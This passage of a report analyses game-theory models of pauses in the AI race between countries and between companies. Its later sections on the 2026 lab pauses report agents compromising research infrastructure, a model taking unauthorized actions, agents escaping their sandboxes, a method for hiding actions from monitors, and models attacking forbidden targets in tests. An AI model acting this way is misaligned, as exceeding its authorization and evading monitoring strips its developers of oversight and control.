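| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the inspections. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the gap would miss this change.

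This deterrence is weak, because a country that cheated anyway would avoid being caught about two times in three. Catching nine cheaters out of ten within the first 12 months would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

The date changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
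|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81 percent | 2.5 |
| Follower relies entirely on its own research | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |

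An agreement between countries with similar research abilities is the hardest to keep, because a follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner. Halving the cost of monitoring would help. The agreement would then need a window of only about 3.5 months, which is shorter than the 4.4 months that even a follower with as much compute as the leader needs to catch up at the start.

Matching safety research makes the pause itself safer, which raises the value of complying without making cheating any more attractive. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk during and after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Sharing the work could add about six and a half months to the agreement, as long as checking it takes few resources.

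Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the US and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any agreement in the table. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and all training would take place in audited facilities. Gan's results suggest that a five-year pause would need either measures like these that keep getting cheaper or better as compute grows, or limits on the growth of compute.

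The payoffs in these examples assume a fairly mild danger. In Gan's main scenario, a race carries an 80 percent risk, which is so high that the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, the threat is believable from the beginning, but the agreement holds only for the first few days. After that, it is worth too little to justify monitoring.

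A leader that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to fear cheating, since being overtaken counts as a defeat in the game. Even when the agreement can hold, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race, so each has to trust the other to comply.

Gan's model counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring could reveal. He cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who see enough of a rival's research to catch cheating might also learn how to copy that research. In a model of the last stage of the race, Tan finds that verification slows the race while countries are still developing AGI but makes the situation less stable near the end, when one of them could break out.

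## What changes when a company pauses and not a whole country?

A company that pauses alone has much less time before rivals catch up than a country does, because its rivals are closer behind. The United States leads China by roughly four to eight months. Among companies, Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay in first place of about seven weeks.

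If seven weeks were a true lead, a rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up in a little over six weeks. The same calculation gives 4.4 months for a six-month lead. A rival that got half of its progress from diffusion would need about ten weeks. In Gan's two-country example, the leading country can pause for up to 12 months and keep its lead, but a single company that paused that long would be behind for most of the year.

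But the country loses little when only one of its companies pauses. If OpenAI paused and Anthropic moved into first place, the US would keep nearly all of its lead over China. The risk of falling behind China is therefore a weak objection to one company's pause. A better objection is that the pause achieves little while the other companies continue.

### What a place on the index measures

Suppose two companies are equally good at research and take turns releasing a model every seven weeks. Each new model is the best so far, so first place changes hands every seven weeks. The seven-week gap comes from the release schedule, and neither company has a real lead.

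A company can also be further ahead than the index shows if it keeps its best model private. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Five days later, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had written a proof for a famous unsolved problem in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

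A single score also averages skills that matter differently in a race. By mid-November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 percent higher on a test called Agents' Last Exam and cost a twentieth as much to run. If companies are racing to automate AI research, the low cost could matter more than the score, because a company could run many more copies.

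### Three companies and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies his takeoff model to three equal companies with no foreign rival. Each has its own compute, chooses what share to use for capability research, and keeps to that share until its AI reaches the top of the scale. Safety research always gets 5 percent of the compute, and the rest serves customers. Each company's systems account for a third of the total danger, and a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all three.

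If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser. Finishing early improves a company's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize, because customers can switch to a later model. A company that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish at the same time.

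If a company finishes one month later, its chance of winning the prize falls, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Receiving its profits later lowers the payoff by another 0.25 percent. To make up for this 2.75 percent, the delay has to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.0275. But the delay reduces only the danger from the company's own systems, which is a third of the total. The company therefore slows down only if the same delay by all three companies would lower the hazard by three times as much, or about 0.083.

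If a common rule sets the same research share for every company, a delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. The only loss is the 0.25 percent, while the hazard from all three companies falls. Another month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower.

| What the companies do | Compute for capability research | Time to the top of the scale | Risk of catastrophe |
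|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts its own danger in full | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Choose alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Follow the best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

How much the contest for the prize adds to the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each company first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75.

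These shares depend partly on how Gan set up the model. Nobody has measured how much a head start improves a company's odds, so he chose the value that makes companies spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of that spending the other motives don't explain. A company that raced because it trusted itself more than its rivals, a motive Tan calls a "saviour premium," would look the same in this model as one that raced for money.

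### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one company to the common rule's 0.06 percent and lets the other two choose freely. They slow from 50 to 35 percent, because each now expects to win about half the time and has more to lose in a catastrophe. Total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds everyone. By Gan's formulas, roughly 14 of these 18 percentage points come from the company's own restraint and 4 from its rivals slowing down.

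The careful company finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1 percent. By the same formulas, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If all three companies followed the rule, each would expect more than three times its payoff in a race.

This restraint lasts for the whole takeoff, so a pause of a few weeks would achieve much less. If the prize were smaller compared with what the losers keep, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

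Safety requirements alone don't stop the race in this model. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, Gan finds that they would put all the rest into capability research. The risk would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

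Full openness would work better. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish, which Gan does not account for.

### How a foreign rival limits domestic rules

Gan's common rule needs 69 months to bring the risk down to 6 percent. The AI Futures Project thinks American rules alone can gain at most a year or so before China catches up. With that limit, the best common rule in Gan's model leaves a 47 percent risk. He finds elsewhere, though, that a pause at the start makes better use of a year than an even slowdown.

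The AI Futures Project compares four rules that the US government could impose:

| Rule | What auditors check | A weakness the project sees |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all compute serving outside customers | That the customers are real | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies divide their compute | Publishing may make the safety research less useful |
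| AI research only with models at least nine months old | Whether a model's work counts as AI research | The rule limits speed, which only roughly tracks risk |
| A ceiling on each company's risk | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk | Companies would press the assessors for low estimates |

It would start with the simplest rule, then adopt either the second or the third as it moved toward the risk ceiling. Any of these rules could apply to all American companies at once, so no company would fall behind a domestic rival by complying.

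Auditors can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so the second rule would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they ran on their safety compute, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might avoid using their best methods in safety experiments, since rivals would see them. The project would therefore begin with a 5 percent minimum and raise it if the arrangement worked.

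Foreign rivals also affect how much companies should publish. With an international agreement, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish all their AI research. Without one, it would require only safety research, because publishing everything would help China catch up. Regulators would also struggle to choose a target for the risk ceiling, since they wouldn't control the companies behind the American risks.

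The project's members are confident that strict limits should begin roughly when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all support trying out milder ones.

A rule that makes companies wait before releasing a model can make the released model worse. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies whose products get better and safer with time, while the first to release wins more customers. Suppose both would release at month 10, and a law then requires them to wait three months between finishing a model and releasing it. They would finish at month 7 and still release at month 10, with a worse model. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem.

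Qi's result holds only if companies can't improve a model while they wait. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is different because companies could still fix a new model's faults, though they would be restricted in using it to build the next one. Qi's paper is a preliminary draft, and its assumption that better models always do less harm leaves out the main danger in race models.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

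Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Few companies would ever have such a lead when first place changes hands every few weeks.

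Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, arguing that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. Gan's three-company model supports the weaker claim that one company's restraint removes about a quarter as much risk as a common rule would, while the company that slows down bears the loss. Kaplan's claim would be right in Tan's model, where a rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment.

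### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In 2026, companies paused only parts of their work, and only for weeks. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The attack by its agents on Hugging Face |
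| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack and Astra's hacking abilities |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks, announced around the end of August | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, ending 1 October | A research model that gained limited internet access |

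OpenAI's first pause followed an emergency. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that some small experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

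These pauses can't show whether a company that stops will lose its lead. Two weeks is less than a third of the median stay at the top of the index, and capability research never stopped completely. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest run. The company says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but outsiders can't convert this into months of lead lost without knowing how fast it would otherwise have moved.

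The pauses also weren't clearly unilateral. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause followed incidents of its own, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, so pausing may not have set either company back much relative to the other.

Neither company seems to have paused because the other did. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training. The companies seem to have been dealing with separate accidents, so their pauses are weak evidence that one company's restraint leads others to slow down.

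Rivals could hardly have responded in time anyway. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced it only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, twice as long as the pause, competitors without inside information couldn't be sure the pause was over. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delays like this make joint restraint harder to sustain.

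### What the time bought

The September pause produced safety gains, mostly in security. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the patches.

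Gan's basic calculations assume that what companies learn about one model protects against the next, which is less clear. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In simulated hacking tests designed to get models to cheat, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Later that month, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

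One disappointing model doesn't refute the assumption, but it is a reason to be cautious about any calculation in which safety knowledge never goes out of date.

Shelving GPT-6.1 did not keep OpenAI behind for long. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity.

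In the pause under way by early December, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause alone. A rival with equal compute would need about six weeks to make up a seven-week lead. But the delay covers only that model's training, not all of Anthropic's capability research, so it is narrower than the pauses in the race models.
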